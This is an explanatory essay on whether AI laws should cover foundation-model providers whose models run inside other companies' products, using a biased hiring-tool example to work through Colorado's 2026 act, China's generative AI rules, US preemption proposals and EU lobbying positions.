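# Should AI governance cover the companies that supply foundation models to other companies' products?

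## The layers of an AI product and the companies in them

Many AI products run on a model that a different company trained. Usually it is a foundation model, a large AI model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. (EU law calls the category it regulates "general-purpose AI models.") The same model can write a children's story, draft a contract, debug a program or score a job application. A handful of large companies train the leading foundation models and sell access to them, and many others build products on top. When one of those products harms somebody, lawmakers and courts have to decide which of the companies behind it should answer for the harm.

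This division of labour is fairly new. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues recount in *AI Supply Chains* (2025) that a single organisation used to build a predictive model from end to end. Outsourcing started with data collection and labelling, spread to training, and sped up sharply after 2022, when other businesses could adapt models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini. Cost explains much of this change. In *Global AI Governance*, Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer give a conservative 2024 estimate of around 100 million dollars for developing a model as capable as GPT-4. Few firms that want to sell hiring software or a medical note-taker can spend that much.

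### The stack

People in the industry use the term "AI stack" for the layers that an AI product depends on. In *AI Neutrality*, Ramzanali and Rajan (2026) count four layers (chips, cloud computing, foundation models and applications) and use ChatGPT to show how they fit together. A person types into the chatbot, which is the application, and a GPT model produces the answer. OpenAI trained that model largely on Nvidia chips in Microsoft's data centres.

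Chip companies supply the processors. Cloud companies rent out those processors, along with storage and networks, for training and running models. Nearly all AI deployments depend on Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud, according to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025). Neither kind of company normally influences what a model answers.

The model provider trains the foundation model and supplies it to other companies. It chooses the training data, shapes how the model responds to requests, and decides when the model is fit to release. The application builder turns the model into a product. Often it leaves the model unchanged, writes standing instructions for it, connects it to a database of documents, and builds a user interface. Sometimes it also fine-tunes the model, which means training it further for a narrower use.

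The layer above the application is the deployer, the organisation that uses the finished product in its own work, such as an employer or a hospital. The deployer chooses the task, supplies its own material and decides what to do with the output. The last layer is the recipient, whom *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes as someone who experiences what the AI does without having had any part in producing it.

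Anyone who reads further will find "deployer" used in two senses. Reed and colleagues use it for the company that adapts the model, as do Hacker and colleagues. The EU's AI Act uses it for the organisation at the end of the chain, as the previous paragraph does.

A stack also oversimplifies how these companies are connected. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, started from 36 model providers, searched public documents from November 2022 to October 2026, and found a network of about 9,700 organisations. They call a company upstream of another if the first supplies something the second needs for its AI work, so the same company can be upstream in one deal and downstream in another. Some links form loops, as when data from users goes back into training. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*,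 single out two kinds of middlemen: adapters, which modify a model for a particular field, and integrators, which put it inside a larger system.

The model layer has far fewer companies than the layer above it. Ramzanali and Rajan cite an analysis by the investment firm Menlo Ventures in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together received 88 percent of spending on access to foundation models.

### How a model reaches the application builder

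With API access, the model stays on the provider's or a cloud company's servers. The builder's software sends requests and receives answers through an application programming interface (a channel between two programs). Whoever runs the model can also replace or withdraw it. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require faster retirement, but may give as little as two weeks' notice for preview models. It gave exactly six months' notice that GPT-5 will shut down on December 11, 2026. A provider can also cut off a customer. In 2025, as Ramzanali and Rajan recount, Anthropic gave Windsurf, the maker of a popular coding tool, five days' notice that it would cut off access to some Claude models. The press had just reported that OpenAI, Anthropic's chief competitor, was about to buy Windsurf.

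A cloud company may resell access to a model. Amazon began offering OpenAI's models through its Bedrock service in April 2026 and added GPT-6 Astra in September (Amazon, 2026). The builder sends its requests to Amazon, can count the bill against its existing Amazon contract, and does not have to share its data with OpenAI. The arrangement appeals to OpenAI because it offers a chance to win business customers on whatever cloud they already use, according to Axios' *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers* (2026). The drawback for regulators is that the company that trained the model may see very little of the product built on it.

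Open weights weaken the link between the provider and the companies using its model even further. The provider publishes the model's trained parameters, and anyone with suitable computers can run and change the model without sending requests to the provider. The provider can still attach conditions. Ramzanali and Rajan point out that Meta's Llama models and others like them come with licences that heavy users have to sign.

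Fine-tuning on the provider's servers ties the two companies together more closely than any of these. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes it as co-creation, in which the provider contributes the base model and computing power, the builder contributes specialised data and knowledge of the field, and the provider earns money from the extra computing. The builder uploads examples of good answers and gets back a customised model that it can use but usually cannot download. OpenAI is closing this service, according to its *Supervised fine-tuning* guide. New users can no longer join, and existing customers will be unable to start new training jobs from January 6, 2027. Models they have already tuned will run until OpenAI retires the base model. Fine-tuning is still available elsewhere, and Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* explains how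 to do it with Google's models.

Some companies need no supplier because they make both the model and the product built on it. OpenAI makes the GPT models and ChatGPT, and Anthropic makes Claude and the coding tool Claude Code. Amazon, Google and Microsoft design chips, run clouds, offer models and sell applications. Model makers may also enter hiring. Fortune (2025) reported that in September 2025 OpenAI announced plans for a jobs platform that would use AI to match candidates with employers. "Model provider" therefore describes a company's role in a particular transaction. A law that exempted model providers would still cover OpenAI for ChatGPT, but not when another company used the same model in its own product.

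### What governance covers

AI governance is a loose term. Four things matter for deciding which companies it should reach.

The first is statutory duties, which a company must meet before or while it sells or uses a product. New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. The EU's AI Act treats AI for recruitment as high-risk and imposes more duties.

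A regulator supervises a company by checking on it and can make it change what it does. A British bank answers to its financial regulator for how it uses AI, regardless of who trained the model. Regulators also need tests for detecting problems such as discrimination. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) build on the four-fifths rule from US employment law. Under this rule, if a protected group's selection rate is less than 80 percent of the majority group's rate, that counts as initial evidence of discrimination, and the employer has to show that the selection method relates to the job.

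Civil liability applies after harm occurs, when an injured person sues and a court decides who pays. Voluntary standards, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, are not binding by themselves, though courts and customers may treat them as a measure of reasonable care.

A company can fall under one of these and escape another. It might have no statutory duties at all and still lose a lawsuit.

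### A job applicant ranked down

Suppose company A supplies a general-purpose model by API. Company B uses it to build a tool that ranks job applications. Employer C buys the tool and interviews the applicants ranked near the top. The tool turns out to have been ranking one group of applicants below others who are equally qualified. The applicants who lost out dealt only with C, and most have probably never heard of A or B.

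What went wrong? Researchers have found plausible faults at nearly every layer, and for hiring in particular the evidence is unusually concrete.

The hardware and the cloud are the least likely causes, though they can't be ruled out. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that made Claude's answers worse, on and off, between August and early September 2025. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) relays comments on how hard it is to run one service across three hardware platforms. Such a bug is more likely to scramble the ranking for everyone than to bias it against one group.

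The tilt could come from A's model itself. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested fourteen models, each on 24,024 pairs of made-up candidates who differed only in having a distinctively Black or a distinctively White name. For each candidate, the model had to answer yes or no to a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, had a yes rate 2.12 percentage points higher for White-sounding names. Every later model either showed no significant gap or favoured Black-sounding names, by as much as 3.01 points for a small Llama model. The instructions and candidates were the same for every model, so the differences come from the models. The gaps are small. A three-point gap breaches the four-fifths rule only if the favoured group's success rate is below about 15 percent. But many hiring tools may use the same model, in which case a small tilt affects a lot of people.

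A could also cause the problem by changing models. GPT-4o mini favoured Black-sounding names by 0.61 points in the same audit, and OpenAI will shut it down on January 14, 2027. The recommended replacement, GPT-6 Luna, was not among the fourteen models in the audit. A builder that switched without testing would not know whether its tool's bias had changed.

B can also introduce problems of its own. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), researchers added details that a real hiring tool would contain, such as a company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent. Differences in interview rates between racial and gender groups rose to as much as 12 percent in both commercial and open models. Simple instructions not to discriminate, which had worked in simpler tests, stopped working.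 Problems can also come from B's other components. Hopkins and colleagues sketch a hiring tool that starts with software that reads text off scanned pages. If that software garbles foreign diplomas, for example, their holders will rank lower however fair the model is.

C writes the job posting, and its wording can shift the scores. Kitahara and Yamaguchi had six small open-weight models act as recruiters. Postings for achievement-oriented jobs, which used words like "competitive" and "decisive", lowered the scores of female candidates. Phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered the scores of non-White candidates by much more. The gender result is harder to interpret because the job titles changed along with the wording, whereas the titles stayed fixed in the race experiment. Most of the effect depended on the profile explicitly stating the candidate's gender or race, so B might prevent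 much of it by withholding that information from the model. This would not prevent all bias, since names alone changed the results in Gao and colleagues' audit.

C's staff are supposed to catch a bad ranking, but they may not. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite an experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which 528 people screened résumés alongside a simulated AI with racial preferences. Even when the AI was only moderately biased, participants followed its recommendations up to 90 percent of the time.

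The faults are harder to separate by layer than this sorting suggests. In the case of the 12 percent gap, B added the careers-page text, but a model that responds to such text by favouring one race over another is also faulty. The failure could be described as B's careless design or A's defective component, and the experiment doesn't settle which. Fine-tuning makes faults even harder to separate. Hopkins and colleagues compare the result to a blended soup, because nobody can easily tell from the finished model which ingredient did what. Reed and colleagues add that some risks come from the interaction of several companies' technologies and only appear once the product is in use.

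Workday, a company in roughly B's position, is already being sued. In *Mobley v. Workday*, applicants allege that its AI screening software, which many employers use, disproportionately rejects people on the basis of race, age and disability. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court found it plausible that Workday acted as its customers' agent, since they had delegated to it the job of advancing and rejecting candidates. The law firm Duane Morris notes that a further decision in June 2026, on Workday's motion to dismiss, was not a ruling on the merits. In July the judge refused to let Workday appeal the age-bias question mid-case, according to Law360's docket page for the case. So a company in B's position can at least be required to defend itself in court, even though C made the hiring decision.

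A is one step further removed. It never saw the job posting, had no contact with C, and sells the same model to people who write children's stories with it. But it also trained the model that did the ranking. Wang and colleagues take both facts into account. They argue that regulators should generally target applications rather than models, but they also deny that upstream providers should be exempt from responsibility for downstream harms. Whether A was to blame for this ranking depends on the evidence. The prior question for governance is whether A should be left out because it only supplies the model for B's product.

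## What it means to exclude a model provider

People who argue about exempting model providers from AI governance often have different arrangements in mind, and each leaves a different gap. A legislature might write a law about employers that doesn't apply to model providers at all. It might cover a provider only if the provider knows that a customer is building a hiring tool. Or it might give the provider duties but protect it from lawsuits.

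Exclusion here means any legal arrangement that frees the provider from duties or liability it would otherwise have. It takes five forms:

1. A scope exclusion, where the law's definitions never reach the provider. New York City's Local Law 144 places its bias-audit duty on employers and employment agencies, so it binds C and not A.
2. A knowledge condition, where the law reaches the provider only if the provider intends its model for a regulated use or knows that a customer has put it to one.
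3. A liability shield, which protects the provider from paying, or from punishment, for what others do with the model. It may still have duties of its own.
4. Preemption, where one level of government bars another from regulating model development. In the United States this means Congress overriding the states.
5. A contract-only arrangement, where the provider owes nothing beyond what it has promised its customers.

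A provider is still governed if someone other than its own customers can enforce a duty against it, even if its duties are lighter than other companies' or it answers to a different regulator. Colorado's new law on automated decisions has examples of both. The attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, which is lenient, but the company still has to fix it. Insurers that are subject to the state's separate insurance rules on algorithms count as complying with the law when they practise insurance, because those rules already govern them.

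### Intended purpose

Many product rules depend on a product's intended purpose, which is the use its supplier states for it. The same heart-rate sensor can be a fitness gadget or a medical device, depending largely on what its maker claims it is for. Regulators look for the purpose in instructions, advertising and contracts, so the supplier has much control over which rules it must follow.

This works reasonably well for a product with one main use, but badly for a foundation model like company A's, which has no single use. If the model's purpose is everything a customer may lawfully do, the rules for hiring, medicine and lending all apply to A at once, and if its purpose is nothing in particular, none of them do. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had this problem because it relied heavily on intended purpose and had no separate rules for general-purpose models.

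A legislature can make intended purpose harder to evade by looking beyond the supplier's own description. Colorado's legislators counted a use if the supplier "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted" for it. Hiring therefore counts if the supplier configures the model for a customer to use in hiring, even if its advertisements don't mention that use.

### China's public-service test

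A law can also draw the line by audience. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, apply to companies that use generative AI to serve the public in mainland China. Article 2 excludes companies, universities and research bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public.

However, the summary is misleading for a company in A's position, because Article 22 counts companies that supply their service through a programming interface as service providers. So if B runs a public chatbot on A's model, A can't safely assume that it is only a developer. A company that trains a model and keeps it in the laboratory is clearly excluded. The Measures also require service providers to use foundation models from lawful sources, which gives B a reason to ask where A's model came from.

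Judging by audience means that the Measures cover a joke-writing chatbot that anyone can use but may not cover the tool that ranks job applicants, because only C's recruiters use it. Yet the hiring tool affects people's lives far more. C would still have to follow China's personal information law, which has its own rules on automated decisions. But a provider whose model is used only internally by other companies could fall outside the Measures, however seriously that use affects people.

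### Who counts as a developer in Colorado

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* deals with suppliers in much more detail. The governor signed it on May 14, 2026, to replace the state's 2024 AI Act. Its duties begin on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The new act relies mainly on notices and documentation. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports EPIC's complaint that it drops many of the old act's safety and testing requirements.

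The act concerns "automated decision-making technology", which processes personal data and produces scores, rankings or other output that people use in decisions about individuals. The technology is "covered" when somebody uses it to materially influence a consequential decision, such as whether a person gets a job, a loan or a home. Ranking job applicants counts if the ranking affects who gets an interview. In the hiring example, C is therefore a deployer and B is a developer.

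A's position is harder to work out. A company doing business in Colorado becomes a developer in one of three ways: by supplying a covered technology, by developing a component meant for one, or by substantially modifying a technology so that it becomes covered. The second fits A best. If A advertises its model for screening applicants, or signs a contract with B that names hiring, it has developed a component for a covered technology. If A sells a general-purpose model and never mentions hiring, it probably hasn't. A lawyer could also argue that A supplies a covered technology, since a model that reads résumés and returns a ranking itself comes close to the definition of a decision-making technology.

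Two exceptions then remove many suppliers from coverage. One is for a "preceding developer", a company whose technology an unaffiliated party has modified in a way that changes its intended use. If B fine-tunes A's general model into a hiring tool, A has a good case for this exception. If B only writes standing instructions for the model, the case is weaker, because it isn't clear that B has modified anything. If A offers the model for any lawful purpose, it is also unclear whether B has changed its intended use.

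The other exception is for a company whose component ends up in a covered technology without the company's "actual knowledge". Read literally, this could protect even a company that markets its model to makers of hiring software, as long as it never heard about the particular tool. The legislators did not hold component suppliers to the stricter standard used elsewhere in the act, where an update counts as material if the developer "knows or reasonably should know" that it is likely to affect the technology's performance.

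The table runs the hiring example through these definitions. No court has interpreted them yet, so most of the answers are only probable.

| What happened | Company A under the Colorado act |
|---|---|
| A advertises its model for ranking applicants and helps B set it up | A developer, since A marketed the component for this use and knows about it |
| B's contract with A names hiring, and B uses the model unchanged | Probably a developer |
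| A sells B general API access and never learns what B is building | Probably not a developer |
| B fine-tunes A's model into a hiring tool that A never had in view | Probably not a developer, and this exception has no knowledge test |
| A's terms forbid hiring decisions and B ignores them | Probably not a developer; even if A were one, the act would not hold it liable for a use it never intended or contracted for |

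Even when A is a developer, its duties are uncertain. A developer must give deployers a description of the intended uses and known harmful uses, the categories of training data as far as it knows them, the known limitations, and instructions for monitoring and human review. It must also tell them about material updates, which can include changes to a model's parameters. This would be useful when a provider replaces one model with another whose biases nobody has measured. But a developer owes this information to the deployers of a covered technology that it developed. A developed only a component, and its customer, B, is not a deployer. The definition of "developer" includes component makers, but the section on duties doesn't clearly assign them any, and no clause requires A to tell B anything.

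The exclusion also affects the rejected applicant. After an adverse decision, C has to explain what part the technology played and how to request more information, including the name of the technology and its developer. The applicant could learn about B this way, but if A is not a developer, C does not have to mention A.

### Chatbots and acceptable use policies

A further exception depends on the provider's own contract terms. The act exempts technology that communicates with consumers in natural language, to inform them or answer their questions, if it meets two conditions. The first is that no one contracts, advertises, markets, configures or intends it for use in a consequential decision. The second is that an acceptable use policy forbids using its output in such a decision.

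The exception suits a chatbot such as ChatGPT better than a model that only B's software uses. Suppose one of C's recruiters pastes twenty résumés into a chatbot and asks for the best five. The chatbot's supplier has a policy against this, but the recruiter intends to use the answer in a hiring decision. The first condition refers to intention "by a person", without specifying whose. If the recruiter's intention counts, the exception fails and C has to give applicants the required notices. If only the supplier's intention counts, the chatbot is not a decision-making technology, and C could escape the notice duties by breaking its supplier's rules. A court would have good reason to prefer the first reading.

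The chatbot's maker does well under either reading, because it owes documentation only for uses it marketed, configured, contracted or licensed. The act does not require it to check whether anyone obeys the policy, so a few lines in its terms of service may be enough.

### Fault and indemnities

The act also covers lawsuits, though it creates no new right to sue. When somebody brings a discrimination claim under existing state law, the court divides the fault among developers and deployers according to how much each contributed. If an applicant's damages are $100,000 and the court assigns 50 percent of the fault to C, 30 percent to B and 20 percent to A, then A's share is $20,000. The act doesn't create joint and several liability, which lets an injured person collect the whole sum from any one wrongdoer, but it preserves any that existing law allows. Where existing law doesn't allow it and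 B is bankrupt, the applicant may never collect B's $30,000.

This part also shields developers from some liability. A developer is liable in such a case only to the extent that the deployer used the technology in a way the developer intended, marketed, configured or otherwise provided for. The act does not affect separate liability under state law, product liability or federal claims.

If A is not a developer, the act does not assign it a share of the fault. A court following the wording would divide all the fault between B and C, even if A's model caused most of the tilt. B and C would therefore pay for A's contribution to the harm, at least at first, though B might then try to recover money from A under their contract or under ordinary liability law.

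Companies often deal with such risks through indemnities, which are promises to cover another company's losses. The act voids an indemnity that would protect a developer or deployer from damages for its own discriminatory acts. If C had promised to cover B's losses from a biased ranking, B could not enforce that promise. A developer that met its documentation duties can still rely on an indemnity if the customer used the technology in a way the developer never provided for. Insurance also remains available. Holland & Knight (2026) tell companies to review their AI vendor contracts immediately. The ban covers contracts between developers and deployers and contracts for using the technology in consequential decisions. It is less clear how far the ban applies to A's contract with B, because a contract for general API access may be neither.

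### Whether a knowledge test rewards not knowing

The argument for requiring knowledge is that a company with many thousands of customers can't prepare for every use they find for its product, and it seems unfair to hold the company responsible for a hiring tool it had never heard of.

This exclusion gives A a reason not to find out what its customers are building. If A asks new customers, it will learn that some are building hiring tools, and it may then count as a developer. It can avoid this by not asking, by reading usage logs only for security, or by selling through a cloud company that deals with the customers. None of these steps makes the ranking fairer, and some make problems harder to find.

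The incentive to avoid learning what customers are building is probably weaker than it first appears, at least for a large provider. Sales staff want to know so that they can sell customers more, and big customers want help with setting up. Advertising a model for recruitment brings in business. US courts sometimes treat a person who deliberately avoids learning a fact as if they knew it, though it is unclear whether Colorado's courts would do so here. The incentive matters most where a provider gains little from knowing, as with small customers who sign up online and pay by card.

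A surely knows that some of its customers use its model to rank job applicants, but that is different from knowing that B does. An employee on A's support desk may have helped B with its code without telling anyone else, or an automated abuse filter may have labelled B's traffic as recruitment. The act has no rule for deciding whether either counts as A's actual knowledge.

The exception depends on what A knew when the component went into the tool. But the documentation duties can also start when a developer "becomes aware" that people are using its technology for consequential decisions, if that use is consistent with the intended and contracted uses. It is therefore unclear whether a later letter from B or the attorney general would subject A to those duties. To reduce the reward for ignorance, a legislature could adopt the "reasonably should know" standard, or require providers to ask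 business customers whether they plan a regulated use. Asking once at sign-up would take little effort, but it would not help with open-weight models, because the provider may never deal with the people who use them.

### Third-party conduct and the White House framework

On March 20, 2026, the White House published recommendations for a national AI law. According to Biometric Update's summary, the White House wants Congress to replace state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" with a minimally burdensome national standard, while preserving some state authority. It also recommends a liability shield that would prevent states from penalising AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. The recommendations have no legal force of their own.

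A rule that protects a model provider whenever a third party broke the law could remove most of the legal pressure to build safeguards against misuse, since most of those safeguards exist to stop third parties. If a fraudster uses a provider's model to write convincing letters to pensioners, a state that fines the provider for the fraud is punishing it for somebody else's crime. But the state could instead fine the provider for releasing the model with no safeguards against writing such letters. That fine would punish the provider's own design decision, although the decision did harm only because of what the fraudster did.

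The distinction is even less clear in hiring. Under the reasoning behind the four-fifths rule, an employer can break the law without meaning to. If the disparity came from A's model, then C's unlawful conduct consists largely of relying on A's design. A state penalty against A could then be described as a penalty for A's own design or for C's conduct.

Congress could choose a narrow version, which stops states only from treating the third party's act as A's own. This would change little, since a state could still penalise A for careless testing or missing safeguards. A broad version would protect A from state penalties whenever the harm came through somebody's unlawful act. Strangely, A would then be protected if C's use of the ranking was illegal, but not if it was harmful and legal. The word "penalise" clearly covers fines, but it might not cover damages that a court awards to a rejected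 applicant.

Colorado's protection is easier to apply because it depends on whether A provided for the use, not on whether C broke the law. Whether A provided for the use can mostly be determined from advertisements, contracts and configuration records.

### Barring the states from regulating model development

Congress has produced two main texts on this. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. As Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, describes it, the draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States would have kept their general laws and their power over anything that happens at or after a model's deployment. In exchange, companies that had trained a frontier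 model and had at least $500 million in annual revenue would have taken on binding federal duties. ("Frontier" here means the largest and most capable models.)

The obvious gap is that model providers below the revenue line would have been free of state rules on development without coming under the federal ones. The line between development and deployment would also have caused disputes. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Trahan's office said the override would reach a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Colorado's requirement that developers describe the categories of their training data looks similar, so the override might have reached it too, even though developers meet it when they supply a finished product. In *US Federal*, DLA Piper expected many other state laws to survive, such as those on companion chatbots.

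The draft's override of state law drew heavy criticism. The consumer group Public Knowledge warned that it would prevent states from adopting even light rules on transparency and evaluation. After seven weeks of comments, the sponsors narrowed the override to the catastrophic risks that the federal rules address, and Public Knowledge switched to supporting the bill (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*).

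The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July, places its federal duties on model providers. Under the bill, a company "deploys" a frontier model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Supplying a model to another company therefore triggers duties for the provider, if the provider trained the model with more than 10^26 computing operations.

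The bill described in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) would cover every frontier developer, with heavier duties for larger ones. All of them would have to publish a report on a new model's capabilities, intended uses and risk assessments, and report critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and pay for a yearly independent audit. Those above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would need continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

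The bill's liability shield protects the verification organisations, not the developers. Someone harmed by a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury.

This bill would stop states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in only three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing of that risk, and incident reporting. States could still apply general laws, regulate deployers and users, and protect minors. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or help with a biological weapon. A biased hiring tool falls far below that threshold, so the federal duties would not help the rejected applicant, but Colorado's rules would remain in force.

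The bill's federal duties apply only above the computing threshold, but its section restricting the states defines a developer as anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, with no threshold. A state could therefore be barred from requiring a smaller developer to file incident reports on catastrophic risks, even though that developer owes no federal reports. This gap could widen as companies learn to train capable models with less computing, because the bill lets the responsible official raise the threshold but not lower it.

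None of this is law as of early December 2026. The June draft's other parts became eleven separate bills, which cleared the House Science Committee in July, but Saxena reported that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were drafting their own bill, which would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

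Democrats won both chambers in November, and Trahan is now reworking the House bill, perhaps without Obernolte, who has not signed on to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Her November 19 outline proposes "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override only weaker state laws. The full text had not come out by the end of November (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Bills that don't pass before this Congress ends in early January will have to start again.

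The two House texts are easy to confuse. Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that, at a panel on December 1, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia criticised a three-year override in the frontier bill because "three years is a lifetime in AI". But the three-year limit comes from the June draft. The FRONTIER Act's override, as introduced, is much narrower and has no end date.

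Whether preemption excludes a provider depends on what rules, if any, the higher government substitutes for the ones it removes. Under floor preemption with strong federal duties, only the weaker set of rules would stop applying to A. If the federal government overrode the existing rules without imposing duties of its own, A would be bound only by general law and its contracts.

The executive branch has also tried to restrain the states without waiting for Congress. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides laws like Colorado's old AI Act where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law, Broadband Breakfast reported. Neither action has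 freed A from any duty so far.

### When only the contract is left

Provider A can use the acceptable use policy in its contract to forbid its customer B from ranking job applicants, or to require human review or bias testing, and it can cut B off for breaking these rules. A can also make commitments to B in the contract, such as giving notice before it retires a model.

The applicant has no part in the arrangement between A and B, so she usually can't enforce A's policy against B, and she can't make A enforce it. A can drop the ban on hiring decisions next month if it wants B's business. If a cloud company resells the model, A and B may have no direct contract. If the model's weights are open, A may never find out who is breaking its licence.

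A model provider is rarely bound only by its contracts, because ordinary liability law usually still applies. Even if Colorado's act doesn't cover A, an injured person can try to sue it for negligence or for supplying a defective product, although courts limit claims against component makers. To leave A bound only by its contracts, lawmakers would have to combine a scope exclusion, so that no statute gave it duties, with a liability shield broad enough to stop those lawsuits.

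## The argument for regulating only applications

Many people who want to leave model providers out of the law still want to regulate AI at the point of use. Under application-only regulation, the law places duties on the companies that build and use AI products but not on the company that trained the model. In the hiring example, B and C would have to check the ranking tool for bias, and A would not. This is a scope exclusion, and its supporters disagree on whether A should also be protected from lawsuits.

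The argument has four premises:

1. Harm from AI depends on how people use it.
2. The application builder or the deployer chooses the use and knows it best.
3. Legal duties should fall on whoever chooses and knows the use.
4. Duties on model providers would add cost, slow innovation and favour large firms, with little gain in safety.

Therefore the law should regulate applications only.

The model that ranks job applicants also writes children's stories, which don't affect anyone's chances of getting a job. C, the employer, knows what job it is filling, and B, the toolmaker, knows what its tool does with a résumé. A, the model supplier, knows neither. Regulating only applications would still put some pressure on A. If the law fines B for a biased tool, B will want a better model and may switch providers. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French model maker Mistral, called this "second order pressure"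 in a podcast interview that TubeGraph summarises.

Premises 1 to 3 support placing duties on builders and deployers, but they don't by themselves support exempting A, because laws often bind several companies at once. For example, a restaurant and its meat supplier both have to follow food-safety rules. The case for exempting A entirely therefore depends mostly on the claim about costs and benefits in premise 4.

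### The lobbying of 2022 and 2023

Companies and governments developed the argument largely while the EU was drafting its AI Act. The Commission's original proposal applied most duties to high-risk uses such as recruitment, and by 2022 EU governments were debating whether to extend some of those duties to general-purpose systems.

In September 2022 OpenAI sent EU officials a white paper that opposed a broad extension of regulation to foundation models. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," the company wrote, though it accepted that customers might put the model to high-risk uses. In hiring, OpenAI said it would not support a customer who used GPT-3 to determine who was eligible for a job, but it might support one who used it to suggest text for job postings that a person then reviewed.

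OpenAI asked for an exemption only for providers that ruled out high-risk uses, periodically assessed possible misuse and took reasonable measures against it. The draft under discussion would have exempted a provider that ruled out high-risk uses in its instructions, unless it had sufficient reason to think that people might misuse the system. OpenAI objected that this could encourage providers to "turn a blind eye to potential risks". Colorado's actual-knowledge test has the same weakness. OpenAI's conditions come close to being duties, though probably much lighter ones than the full high-risk rules.

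*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) reports that Microsoft and Google had similarly argued that the strictest requirements should apply to companies that explicitly set out to use AI for a high-risk purpose. Daniel Leufer of the digital-rights group Access Now read OpenAI's white paper for Perrigo and summed it up as "trust us to self-regulate".

The US government made a more practical objection in October 2022. Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022) quotes the government's warning that risk-management duties would be "technically difficult and in some cases impossible" for all general-purpose providers to meet, because a provider may see little of how customers use its system.

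Mistral, founded in 2023, made the argument more bluntly. Its first model had no moderation and would answer dangerous requests that Meta's, OpenAI's and Google's models refused. Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023) reports that Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said this was deliberate. He compared the model to a programming language and said that responsibility for safe distribution "lies with the application maker", although model companies should supply tools for building guardrails. In a statement that November, which Willison (2023) reproduces, he wrote, "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage."

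Italy, France and Germany took much the same position that month. Their paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), placed the risks "in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself". For foundation models, it proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Every developer would have had to publish a model card describing what the model can do, its limits, and the results of bias studies and security tests. A governance body could have checked the cards. There would have been no penalties at first, but they might have followed if developers kept breaking the transparency rules.

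Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, put the position more simply to Reuters, according to The Decoder: "regulate the applications and not the technology". His version omits the model cards, which model providers would have had to produce. Fifteen industry associations led by CCIA Europe also urged the EU's negotiators to regulate only high-risk applications of these models.

### The AI Now brief

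Opponents had published their case in April 2023. Gebru, Hanna and colleagues (2023), in *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI" in the EU's AI Act*, addressed EU lawmakers directly, and the AI Now Institute released the brief with more than 50 signatories. Its five considerations were:

1. General-purpose AI is a broad category. The law should also cover image recognition, speech recognition and other adaptable models, rather than just chatbots.
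2. The models carry risks of their own, such as biased output and leaks of personal data, and nobody can effectively reduce these at the application layer.
3. Regulation should cover the whole product cycle, starting with data collection. Otherwise developers can profit from distant products without taking responsibility for them.
4. A developer should not be able to give up responsibility through a standard legal disclaimer.
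5. Regulators should avoid narrow tests that could turn into a box-ticking exercise, and should consult widely on how to evaluate models.

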